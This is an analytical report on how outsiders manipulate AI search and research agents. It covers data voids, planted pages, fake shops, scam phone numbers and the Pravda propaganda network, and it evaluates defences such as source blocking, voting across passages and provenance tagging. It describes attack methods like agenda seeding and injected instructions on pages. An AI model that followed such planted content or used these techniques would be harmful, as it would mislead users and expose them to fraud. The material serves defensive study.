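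The most useful thing to know about a source is whether it would have made the same claim if the claim were false. A good result is stronger evidence when it comes from a reviewer who has published many bad ones, because under Bayes' rule its strength depends on how often that reviewer praises products that don't work. A site that praises everything provides almost no evidence, even if its reviews are unpaid and original.

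A test of independence should also give a probability instead of a pass or fail. In the example of the three weedkiller reviews, a 10% chance of a shared origin left the claim with a 33% chance of being true. If further checks reduced the chance of a shared origin to 1%, the claim's probability would rise to 54%. If they raised the chance of a shared origin to 50%, the claim's probability would fall to 17%, only slightly more than a single review would justify.

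## What manipulation of live AI search has achieved

The clearest cases of outsiders changing a live AI product's answers come from questions on which the system finds almost no sources, and so has too few to compare their origins. Evidence about more ordinary questions is patchier. Much of it comes from firms that sell protection against fraud, and it is easier to count wrong answers than to identify which ones were planted.

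### Questions that almost nobody has answered

In 2018, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, the questions on which little reliable text exists. The concern then was ordinary search engines, where a short list of odd-looking links at least gives a reader some warning. An AI system may remove that warning by turning the same links into a confidently worded paragraph.

In a data void, where almost nothing else matches the query, a single page can determine the answer because the search engine is almost certain to return it. The outcome then depends on whether the model's answer acknowledges the lack of good evidence.

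In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of exploiting a void. One is to build authoritative-looking websites around an obscure term, and the other is to publish a lot of material quickly when news breaks. Voids around breaking news often close within days as reporters catch up, but by then the early pages may already have been collected to train a model. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest treating a topic as suspect if nearly all the pages about it have a low PageRank.

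A void can also exist around a famous name. Millions of pages may mention a shoe brand, but if the brand has no Portuguese website, no legitimate page will give an address for one. Anyone who registers a plausible address can then supply the missing answer.

### The BBC's hot dog test

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little work it takes to fill a void. He had received a tip that people were changing AI answers by publishing posts on their own websites, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote an article for his personal site, which gets little traffic, about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. The article cited a contest in South Dakota and falsely said that he was good at it. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. Germain says in *I hacked ChatGPT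 and Google's AI* that the work took 20 minutes.

Germain used only his own site, whereas Stoner had also edited Wikipedia to support his championship. Germain's result suggests that a single page can be enough to manipulate AI search, even without relying on another site's reputation.

The page was enough on a question with no competition, however. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic showed a flat line. The test is therefore weak evidence about weedkillers, where a similar page would have to displace established reviews.

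Systems also differ in how they handle a void. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing firm Ahrefs put 56 questions about an invented brand to several AI products. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of them correctly, often by saying that the thing in the question didn't exist. Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often wouldn't treat the brand as real because they couldn't find it. This may have been due more to a failed search than to caution, since Google's AI repeated Germain's claim when it found his page.

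Some of the errors in the Ahrefs test had no source. Grok made up artisans and rare stones, and Copilot tended to accept false premises in questions. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted false information.

### What Google changed in its spam policy

On 15 May 2026, three months after Germain's test, Google revised the definition of spam that opens its policy for website owners. Search Engine Land printed both versions. The old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or for manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new one replaces "ranking content highly" with "featuring content prominently" and gives two examples: manipulating the ranking and manipulating generative AI responses.

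The broader wording matters for a page that influences an answer without ranking well, because its owner could have argued that the part of the old definition about ranking didn't apply. It matters less for a page like Germain's, since the old definition already covered a false article written to fool people under "deceive users".

According to PPC Land (2026), the revision adds no new rules, and Google describes it in the changelog as a clarification that existing policies also apply to AI responses. The earlier bans on renting out a site's reputation and on exploiting expired domains therefore cover AI answers too. In a copy of the policy from March 2025, the usual penalty is that Google may rank an offending site lower. Google finds offenders through automated systems and, where needed, human review.

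On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to optimizing websites for its AI features, with advice on valuable, original content and a section on myths about GEO. Google evidently wants site owners to compete for places in AI answers, so it must distinguish acceptable competition from manipulation case by case. The policy includes no figures on how often it does so.

### Fake shops in shopping answers

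Chatbots that recommend fake shops can cost shoppers money. In September 2026 the firm Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, using questions such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. The Verge first reported the results in November. Podqi sells brand protection, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026). Podqi's partner, Gauge, sells analysis of AI search. Both firms benefit if brands worry about what chatbots tell shoppers.

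About 9% of the test's 6,795 answers contained a site that Podqi classed as risky. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The chatbot presented the site as a place to shop in 57% of the affected answers and listed it without comment in 34%. It warned the user in only 9%. About 5% of all answers (57% of 9%) therefore recommended a risky site.

"Risky" covers more than fraud. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi checked 4,437 domains and classed 718 as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A dead domain can't take anyone's money now, although someone could later register it and open a shop there. The headline of Landymore (2026), *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, therefore makes a stronger claim than the data support. Halving the 9% wouldn't reliably give the rate for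 suspected fakes either, because some domains may appear in more answers than others.

How often chatbots cited risky sites depended on the question. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, a plain question about where to buy a brand brought up a risky site in 6% of answers. For a question about the brand's regional sites, the rate was 16%, the highest of the five questions, and the affected brands included about 40 with no local shop. Of the risky sites cited in those answers, 36% had a country ending or the name of a region in their domain. This pattern would be expected if fake shops do best where no real page exists. Large brands were affected about half as often as small ones, which also fits that explanation.

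ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its affected answers and Perplexity in 2%. Warnings were rarest on the plain question about where to buy, when a shopper might most need one; the three chatbots together gave one warning in 82 affected answers to that question. A warning could also be about the wrong sites. ChatGPT told a user that cheap marketplaces were full of Birkenstock copies, then cited a dead domain with Birkenstock's name in it.

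Google welcomed Gemini's result and pointed out that Gemini shows links so that users can check its answers. OpenAI said it was still improving its safeguards. Perplexity replied that it had never claimed to be always right, but didn't explain why it had identified the wrong site as the official website of the clothing brand Stüssy.

### How far the rates depend on what counts

Infobae reports that in another test from 2026, the firm Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Also in 2026, the security company Netcraft asked four chatbots how to log in to the websites of large banks and shops, and reported the results in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. Netcraft earns money by taking down scams, so it also has a commercial reason to publicise them.

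| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable, July 2026 | British retailers | A broken link, a copy or a different business | About 7% of answers that contained web addresses |
| Podqi, September 2026 | Shopping from 151 brands | A suspected fake or a dead domain, even with a warning | About 9% |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Logging in to large banks and retailers | A malicious link | 1.7% |

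Netcraft used the strictest definition and found by far the lowest rate, 1.7%, or about 49 of 2,905 answers. It also chose the best-known companies, whose real login pages are easy to find. Each answer contained about seven links, and the rate per link is lower still, at 0.28% of 20,706. That lower rate may not reassure a user who clicks the first link, which in one Copilot answer led to a page imitating the Wells Fargo login.

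Perplexity did worst in all three tests, so its poor result in Podqi's is less likely to be due to the brands chosen. ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to rank, because ChatGPT failed slightly less often than Gemini in Searchable's test (4% against 5%) but twice as often in Podqi's.

None of these percentages is a rate for everyday use. The firms wrote their own questions, and Podqi included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy. To get an overall rate, a researcher would need to know how often people ask each kind of question:

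overall rate = the sum, over every kind of question, of (its share of all questions × the failure rate for that kind)

Suppose 2% of the questions people ask a chatbot (an invented figure) are about where to buy a brand. If 5% of the answers to those questions recommend a risky site, that is one in a thousand of all the chatbot's answers, which would still reach a large number of shoppers. AI companies have records of what people ask, so they could estimate the real figure far more easily than an outside firm can.

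### Planted telephone numbers

If an AI's answer contains a false telephone number, a fraudster doesn't need the user to visit a website. In September 2026 the firm Vigilance Security described a campaign that used this method, which it calls Dark Sourcery. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the campaign's operators spread false support details for airlines, banks, travel services and technology companies through posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages. They used university and government sites as well as forums and social networks, so both official and ordinary sources could seem to confirm the same number.

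The researchers called some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. These calls are the best evidence in the case because they show that the numbers belonged to fraudsters and were not just old or mistyped.

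The best-known figure, 374 brands, is harder to interpret. It counts the brands whose names the researchers found in use, using a detection system they built themselves. A brand can be included even if no chatbot has ever given a customer the false phone number. Vigilance is also a security firm, so it has an interest in the threat looking large. The number of victims is unknown, and so is how often questions about an airline's phone number lead to a wrong answer.

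Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the researchers took their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that its rewards programme for reporting security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

A result can do harm even if it is hard to reproduce. If a chatbot gives the false number in 5% of its answers, a tester who asks ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it. But if a thousand customers each ask once, about 50 will receive it. Testers need to ask the same question hundreds of times to show whether the problem exists.

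Wrong telephone numbers are especially weak evidence of planted pages, because a wrong number may also come from an old page or another branch, or the model may have made it up. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about companies' numbers to seven AI systems. To attribute an error to a planted page, a researcher has to find the number on a page that the system retrieved, and ideally show that the answer changes when the page is missing. An earlier investigation by the AI security company Aurascape did connect planted pages to scam numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo, but neither Seer's error rate nor these individual cases show how often manipulation causes wrong numbers.

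### The dispute over the Pravda network

Political propaganda raises the same counting problem, and two groups of researchers reached very different results. The Pravda network is a collection of Kremlin-linked websites with no connection to the newspaper of that name. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, inferred that the articles might be intended for machines. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will absorb and repeat it.

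In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, published an audit that seemed to show the tactic working. The audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time and that seven of them cited its articles directly. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published that October in the *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, reported far lower rates and found little evidence of grooming.

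| | NewsGuard's audit | Alyukov and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in March 2025 | Submitted in June 2025, published in October |
| Systems | Ten, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern |
| Questions | About 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims, some of them NewsGuard's |
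| Repeated the falsehood | 33% | 5% |
| Other results | 48% debunked the claim and 18% were inconclusive | 8% referred to a Kremlin-linked disinformation site |

The choice of chatbots probably explains only part of the gap. All four systems in the second study were also in the first. If those four had repeated falsehoods only 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have needed to average about 52% for the overall rate to reach 33%.

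The choice of questions probably matters more. NewsGuard started from stories that it knew the network had published, so every question could make the chatbots fail. That is a reasonable way to test whether a weakness exists, but it will produce a higher failure rate than a broader set of questions about the war. Alyukov and colleagues used only 13 prompts, so replacing one or two could have changed their result a good deal. If one prompt had always brought up a Kremlin-linked site and the other twelve never had, the rate would have been 7.7%, almost exactly what they found.

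The counting rules also differ. The 33% and the 5% both measure repeated falsehoods, but the 8% measures references to a site, and a chatbot can link to a site while refuting it. The 8% and the 33% are therefore not directly comparable.

Timing could have mattered too. The second team submitted its paper about three months after NewsGuard's audit had received wide coverage, so AI companies had time to block the sites and fact-checkers had time to write about the stories. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The same question brought up no Pravda sites in Alyukov and colleagues' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. In a November 2025 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), a writer describes putting that question and another of NewsGuard's to ChatGPT and Copilot, which called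 both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls this quick test anecdotal, but the result is what one would expect if publicity about NewsGuard's audit had helped to fill the data void.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the few references they found to data voids rather than manipulation, but the two explanations overlap. If a chatbot cites a Pravda article because nobody else has covered the subject, the network's decision to publish millions of articles still helped to put that article in the answer. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of how chatbots surface Russian state media, treats data voids as a possible target of hostile states.

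The explanations make different predictions about questions that reliable outlets have covered well. If grooming has changed the models themselves, they should repeat the network's claims even when a search returns good reporting. If voids are the cause, the claims should disappear once such reporting exists. The later tests favour voids but are too small to settle the matter. NewsGuard's audit can't distinguish between the two explanations because it recorded the chatbots' answers but not whether each claim came from training or a live search. Nukta quotes Sadeghi and Blachez's statement that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but that figure is the number of articles the network published, and the chatbots may not have used all of them.

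Newer evidence has barely narrowed the gap. Sadeghi, now at the commercial firm Alethea, still relies on the March 2025 figure in a later summary of the research. Most of the chatbots it covers have since had several new versions.

### Whether fixes last

In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found two cloned shops among the sources of a ChatGPT answer about Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand. Landymore explains in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that the clones imitated websites that had closed. The closure created a data void, because people kept searching for the well-known shop after its real page had gone. OpenAI said it had removed the clones from its search index.

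That removes two sites, but the void remains until somebody publishes a reliable page saying that the shop has closed. A fraudster can register another domain for about the price of the first. Dark Sourcery describes a similar problem with telephone numbers. After a website deletes a false post, archived copies can still supply the number to AI systems.

Existing tests provide little evidence of whether the companies are making progress. Podqi ran both of its rounds in the same month and used a different AI model to classify the sites in each. Netcraft's figures of 34% for 2025 and 1.7% for 2026 aren't comparable, because the first counts every site that the brand didn't control, including unregistered addresses that a model had made up, while the second counts only malicious links. Netcraft considers the newer problem more serious because the 2026 links led to working scams.

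Testing OpenAI's repair properly would mean asking ChatGPT the Russell & Bromley question many times over several months, and asking the same question about other recently closed shops. If only the Russell & Bromley answers improved, OpenAI would have removed two bad sites without making ChatGPT any better at recognising other bad sites.

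## What defences can do about untrustworthy sources

Removing a cloned shop from a search index protects people only until someone builds another. Developers have also tried defences that apply to every page, including bad pages nobody has reported. Each defence relies on an assumption about the attacker, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often get around it.

### Leaving out sites that anyone can edit

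The simplest defence is to stop reading user-generated content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested this on Co-STORM, one of the three open-source systems attacked in the study. The test ran the same 176 questions with and without a block on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The block stops that attack completely, because every page altered in the attack was on one of these platforms.

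Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the lost pages. It read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. A grading model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

According to the paper's abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured losses are very small. Zhang and colleagues argue that their measures miss much of the damage because the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes. This is plausible, since a report on cancelling an internet service could lose every customer's account of what happened and still read well. But the case that blocking does serious damage then rests more on argument than on the measurements. The result may also be different for OmniThink, which reads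 only about six pages per question and so has fewer to spare.

A list of platforms also misses any editable site that isn't on it, such as a gardening forum with its own domain or a section that a newspaper rents out. Reputation scores miss the rented section too.

### Detecting planted text

A more selective system would keep Reddit and remove only the planted comments. Earlier attacks on document collections often used computer-chosen strings of odd words to fool the retriever. Software can detect these strings by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zhang and colleagues tested perplexity and two related measures on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary ones of the same length.

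The planted text was less surprising than the ordinary comments, because a language model had written it and people on Reddit write unevenly. A filter that removes surprising text would remove more of the ordinary comments than of the planted text. Removing unsurprising text instead doesn't help much. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of the three measures would identify the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a rough guide, a cut-off that caught 63% of the planted snippets would also discard about 37% of the ordinary ones.

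A language model could also read each snippet and judge whether somebody planted it. Screening only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls these systems make by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but didn't test how accurate the screening would be. Dong and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4.1-mini missed more than half of the unreliable pages, gives reason to doubt its accuracy.

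The team also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. Manipulated reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other. For Co-STORM, the average similarities were 0.857 and 0.723.

This comparison favours the attacker, since two reports on one question will naturally be more alike than reports on two questions. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Still, a planted recommendation changes perhaps one sentence in a 500-word report, so a measure of overall similarity is unlikely to detect it. A real system also has no clean report to compare with.

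### Telling the model to be careful

Developers can add a warning to the model's standing instructions, which costs almost nothing. Chen and colleagues wrote one based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security. In it, they told the model to rank sources by the quality of their evidence, check that their domains were genuine, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web text as possibly hostile.

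They tested the warning on three of the models that had done badly in the main SearchGEO experiment. They then tested them without the warning inside OpenClaw, the assistant framework, with its default settings. The table shows how often each model endorsed the attacker's product across 264 manipulated cases.

| Model | No defence | With the warning | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
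| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning reduced failures in all three models, by about two-thirds for MiniMax but only about a fifth for Gemini. A seller can seem to meet the demand for independent sources with three pages that look unrelated, and the model has no reliable way to tell that they come from the same seller.

OpenClaw helped two models and made Gemini slightly worse, though Gemini's overall change was only seven cases out of 264 and could be chance. But when the planted page posed as an institution, Gemini's failure rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1% (from 12 to 26 of 44 cases), which is much harder to attribute to chance. On the same pages, the other two models' failure rates fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. Chen and colleagues didn't find out which part of OpenClaw caused these changes, so a developer who has tested a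 model on its own has to test it again inside the product.

The comparison didn't measure false rejection, so it doesn't show whether the warning also made the models refuse good products.

### Voting across isolated sources

Suppose someone asks how high to mow a lawn, and the search returns ten passages. If the model reads them together, one bad passage can affect how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that has the model read each passage separately.

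1. The software puts each passage in a group of its own. (It can also put a few neighbouring passages together.)
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others. If the passage doesn't help, it replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software picks out the keywords in each answer, such as "three inches", and counts how many answers contain each one. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so a planted passage can't gain extra votes by repeating itself.
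4. The software drops the keywords with low counts. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the passages again.

Counting keywords lets the software recognise "three inches" and "keep it at three inches" as the same answer, but it loses too much detail for long answers. RobustRAG therefore has a second version that chooses the text one token at a time. For each group of passages, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds these up across the groups. No group can add more than 1 to a token's total, which limits how much one bad passage can change the result.

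A plain majority vote shows why isolation helps and where it stops helping. Suppose seven of the ten passages say three inches, and the other three say nothing useful and abstain. An attacker now replaces r of the seven good passages with passages that say one inch. The correct answer wins if:

7 − r > r

The correct answer wins 4 to 3 if planted passages replace three good ones, but loses 3 to 4 if they replace four. The attacker does worse if the planted passages push out the useless ones first. Four planted passages would then replace three useless ones and one good one, and the correct answer would win 6 to 4.

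This also gives a way to prove that an answer is safe. The software removes the passages that an attacker could have displaced and counts the remaining votes. If the leading answer is ahead by more votes than the attacker has passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. For example, with three of the good passages removed, the correct answer leads by 4 to 0, and three planted votes can't overturn that lead. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. None of the other defences tested here offers this guarantee.

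On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, its answer would provably stay correct under attack, compared with none for the ordinary system. Against two known attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. But the tests mostly allowed the attacker only one passage out of ten, and the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now very old. With ten groups, the keyword version also needs eleven model calls instead of one, though the first ten can run at the same time.

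Ten planted pages defeat the system completely because they fill the list, and a better voting rule wouldn't help when there are no honest passages to count. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and say that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones. They think an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results, which is reasonable for a popular question. The four pages needed in the mowing example would cost $48 a year at about $12 a domain, so the main obstacle is getting them ranked.

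Reading more passages can restore the correct answer's majority. If 28 of 40 passages give the correct answer and ten planted pages replace ten of those, the correct answer still wins the vote 18 to 10. This works only if the seller doesn't respond by publishing more pages.

In a data void, a single planted page may be enough to determine RobustRAG's answer. RobustRAG lowers the number of votes a keyword needs when few passages contain an answer, so that it doesn't discard every keyword. If nine passages contain no answer and a planted one does, the planted answer wins.

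Voting also works badly for recommendations, because honest reviewers split their votes between many products. According to Luo and colleagues, the proof covers only a single round of searching, not an agent that chooses its next search based on what it has just read.

### A made-up reason to prefer a product

Voting works when honest sources contradict the false claim. Luo and colleagues tested what happens when the false claim is about something that no honest source mentions. They ran 3,520 simulated research tasks in which an agent had to recommend a product from one of 20 categories, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Each category had five invented products with fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. One led on three of the four, so there was a clear right answer. The attacker promoted the product that ranked third.

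The agent searched three times, choosing its later searches based on what it had read. Without an attack, it picked the best product every time. The researchers then planted three pages. In one version, the pages only claimed that the attacker's product was the best. Another version added an instruction to the model. The third, which the researchers call agenda seeding, introduced a made-up criterion, claimed that most reviews overlooked it, and reported that the attacker's product did well on it.

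When each category had 18 honest pages, direct promotion never put the attacker's product first, adding an instruction did so in 5% of runs, and the made-up criterion did so in 16%. With only six honest pages, the rates were 6%, 1% and 28% respectively. The honest pages outweighed the claim that the product was best, but none of them contradicted the made-up criterion, because none covered it. At least 96% of the reports mentioned the criterion.

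Models differed greatly in how they used the criterion. With six honest pages, Qwen3.8-Flash put the attacker's product first in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 7.5%. Every DeepSeek report mentioned the criterion, but it seldom determined the ranking.

The team then tested four defences on these two models. The table combines the results for both collection sizes, and each figure in the first two results columns is based on 160 runs.

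| Defence | Attacker's product first, with the made-up criterion | Best product first, with no attack | Tokens used per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Detecting instructions on pages | 20.0% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Telling the model to verify claims | 8.8% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% | 10,500 |

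The detector caught every page that contained an instruction and wrongly flagged none. It did nothing against the made-up criterion, which involves no instructions, and used 69% more tokens. Dropping stray searches also failed. The agent looked up the criterion less often, but a search about a vacuum cleaner's supposed weakness is still on topic, and the planted pages often appeared in the first round anyway. An earlier ten-question test of this defence, which Luo and colleagues cite, had looked more promising, with the infection rate falling from 38.5% to 18.3%.

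Telling the model to verify claims more than halved the attack's success, but mainly because the model gave fewer recommendations. With this instruction, it named no winner in 12.5% of the clean runs and 22.5% of the attacked ones. During the attack, it also chose the best product only 66.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% without the defence.

The researchers say the experiment shows that agenda seeding is possible, but not how often it would work on real products. One language model wrote all the honest pages, and a simple keyword search stood in for a commercial search engine. A real market also has professional reviewers who might notice the new criterion and reject it.

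### Labels, independence checks and signatures

Provenance tagging did less harm than the other defence that worked. It is based on the idea that pages found by searching for a term will all mention that term, so finding several of them doesn't show that the term matters. When the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the software labels the resulting pages as coming from a single source. The agent is then told not to base its conclusion only on pages with that label.

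The tag is more informative than an ordinary source label, which gives a page's publisher, author and date but not how the agent came to read it. Tagging prevented 8 of the 32 attacks that had succeeded without it, and caused no new ones to succeed. It mislabelled pages in 3.8% of cases, but this did not change any of the clean recommendations.

But the label appeared in only 21.2% of the attacked runs. When a second site also introduced the criterion, tagging prevented just 2 of 30 otherwise successful attacks, because the software counted the two sites as two sources. Luo and colleagues suggest adding evidence such as page histories and links between publishers, but most search tools don't supply those records.

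A digital signature can make one of these records reliable. A publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of a text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the text hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. A certificate links the key to a name. C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches such signed records to files, mainly photographs, video and audio. The record can also list later edits.

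A digital signature shows who published a text, but not whether the text is true. A weedkiller company can put a valid signature on a page of invented test results. The signature still proves that the company published the page, which helps readers if the company has a bad record or would prefer to stay hidden. If a turf laboratory signs its advice, an altered copy will fail the signature check.

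Web browsers and servers already use certificates to confirm which domain a page came from, so a signature adds little when a system fetches a page directly. A signature is more useful when the text passes through an intermediary. AI systems increasingly get pages from search and crawling services run by other companies, and Luo and colleagues point out that such a service could replace text selectively. None of the 34 studies they reviewed examined this kind of attacker.

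If a publisher signs a whole page, AI search software must check the signature before cutting the page up, because a 25-word snippet can't be checked against it. A forum could sign its pages, but this would show only that it hosted a comment, not who wrote it. Many honest pages, including most personal accounts, will also remain unsigned for years, and a system that ignored them would lose much of what it would lose by blocking Reddit.

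### Limiting what a bad answer can do

When planted text gets through, the remaining defence is meant to stop it from causing a purchase, payment or installation without the user's agreement.

The software around the model gives the user's instructions a high integrity level and web text a low one. Under a rule like Biba's low-water mark, anything the model writes after reading web text also gets the low level. The model can still search, read and draft freely, but the software asks the user for approval before the model spends money, installs a program or sends a message on the basis of low-integrity text. This check has to be in ordinary software outside the model, so that the model can't skip it after reading a persuasive page.

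Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best weedkiller for clover. The agent picks a product from a planted page and prepares the order. The software detects that the choice of product and shop came from the web, so it shows the user both names and the price, and waits for approval. If the user had named the shop in the original request, a stricter version could also prevent any web page from changing the shop.

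The protection matters most when an agent would otherwise act alone. If OpenClaw had automatically run the install commands that GPT-5.4-mini gave for invented add-ons, each false recommendation would have put a stranger's program on the user's computer.

Asking users to confirm a purchase doesn't improve the recommendation behind it. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for a product, and 100 get a recommendation that comes from a planted page. Without confirmation, all 100 buy the wrong product. If 30 notice something odd when asked to confirm and decline, 70 still buy it. All 100 received a false answer, and the 70 approved the purchase because they believed the advice they had asked for. The other 900 also had to approve good purchases, which probably teaches people to click without reading.

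Confirmation should work better when it adds information that the planted page couldn't supply. The software could show that the shop's domain was registered last week, or check the add-on against a list that its developer maintains. A spending limit of $50 per order would cap the loss from each order at $50, even if the user approves everything.

Other harms involve no action by the AI system. The people who received false telephone numbers in the Dark Sourcery campaign would have made the calls themselves. Someone who reads that an unproven supplement is safe can buy it in a shop. Luo and colleagues also note that many of these protections work by fixing an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. A deep-research agent has to change its plan as it reads, so these protections can protect what it does with a report but not the direction of its research.

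### How the defences compare

The defences could be combined, since they work at different points. A system could drop the least reliable sites, tag the rest by origin, and ask before spending money. But most of the work Luo and colleagues reviewed uses defences at only one stage. Only 14 of the 34 studies tested a defence, and almost none of those tested it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. So most of the effects in the table come from tests where the attacker wasn't trying to beat the defence. The exceptions are RobustRAG's proof and the two-site test of provenance tagging. The percentages also come from different experiments, so they can't be ranked against each other.

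| Defence | What it assumes | Measured effect | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking user-generated content | Planted text is on a known list of platforms | Removes every page used in the Cornell attack | Report score fell from 4.30 to 4.26; loses first-hand accounts | Editable sites that aren't on the list |
| Filtering by perplexity | Planted text reads oddly | At best, tells planted from ordinary text 67.5% of the time | Discards many honest comments | Fluent text written by a language model |
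| Detecting instructions | Planted text gives orders | Caught every page with an instruction; no effect on the made-up criterion | 69% more tokens | False evidence |
| Warning the model | The model can judge sources when told to | Cut success by about a fifth to two-thirds on three models | Almost no computing cost; effect on good products not measured | Several planted pages that seem independent |
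| Telling the model to verify claims | Honest sources will confirm what matters | Cut success from 20.0% to 8.8% | Correct recommendations without an attack fell from 100% to 86.2% | The model often gives no recommendation |
| Voting across isolated passages | Useful passages outnumber planted ones | 38% of answers provably safe on one set of questions | About one model call per passage | Data voids, a planted majority, and questions on which honest sources disagree |
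| Provenance tagging | A false idea starts from one site | Cut success from 20.0% to 15.0% | Almost none; 3.8% false labels | A second site, which left success at 17.5% |
| Signed content | Publishers sign, and readers know whom to trust | Not tested in these experiments | Penalises unsigned honest pages if a system requires signatures | A publisher who signs false claims |
| Confirmation before actions | The user can spot a bad purchase or installation | Not tested in these experiments | Interrupts good actions too | A user who believes the false answer |
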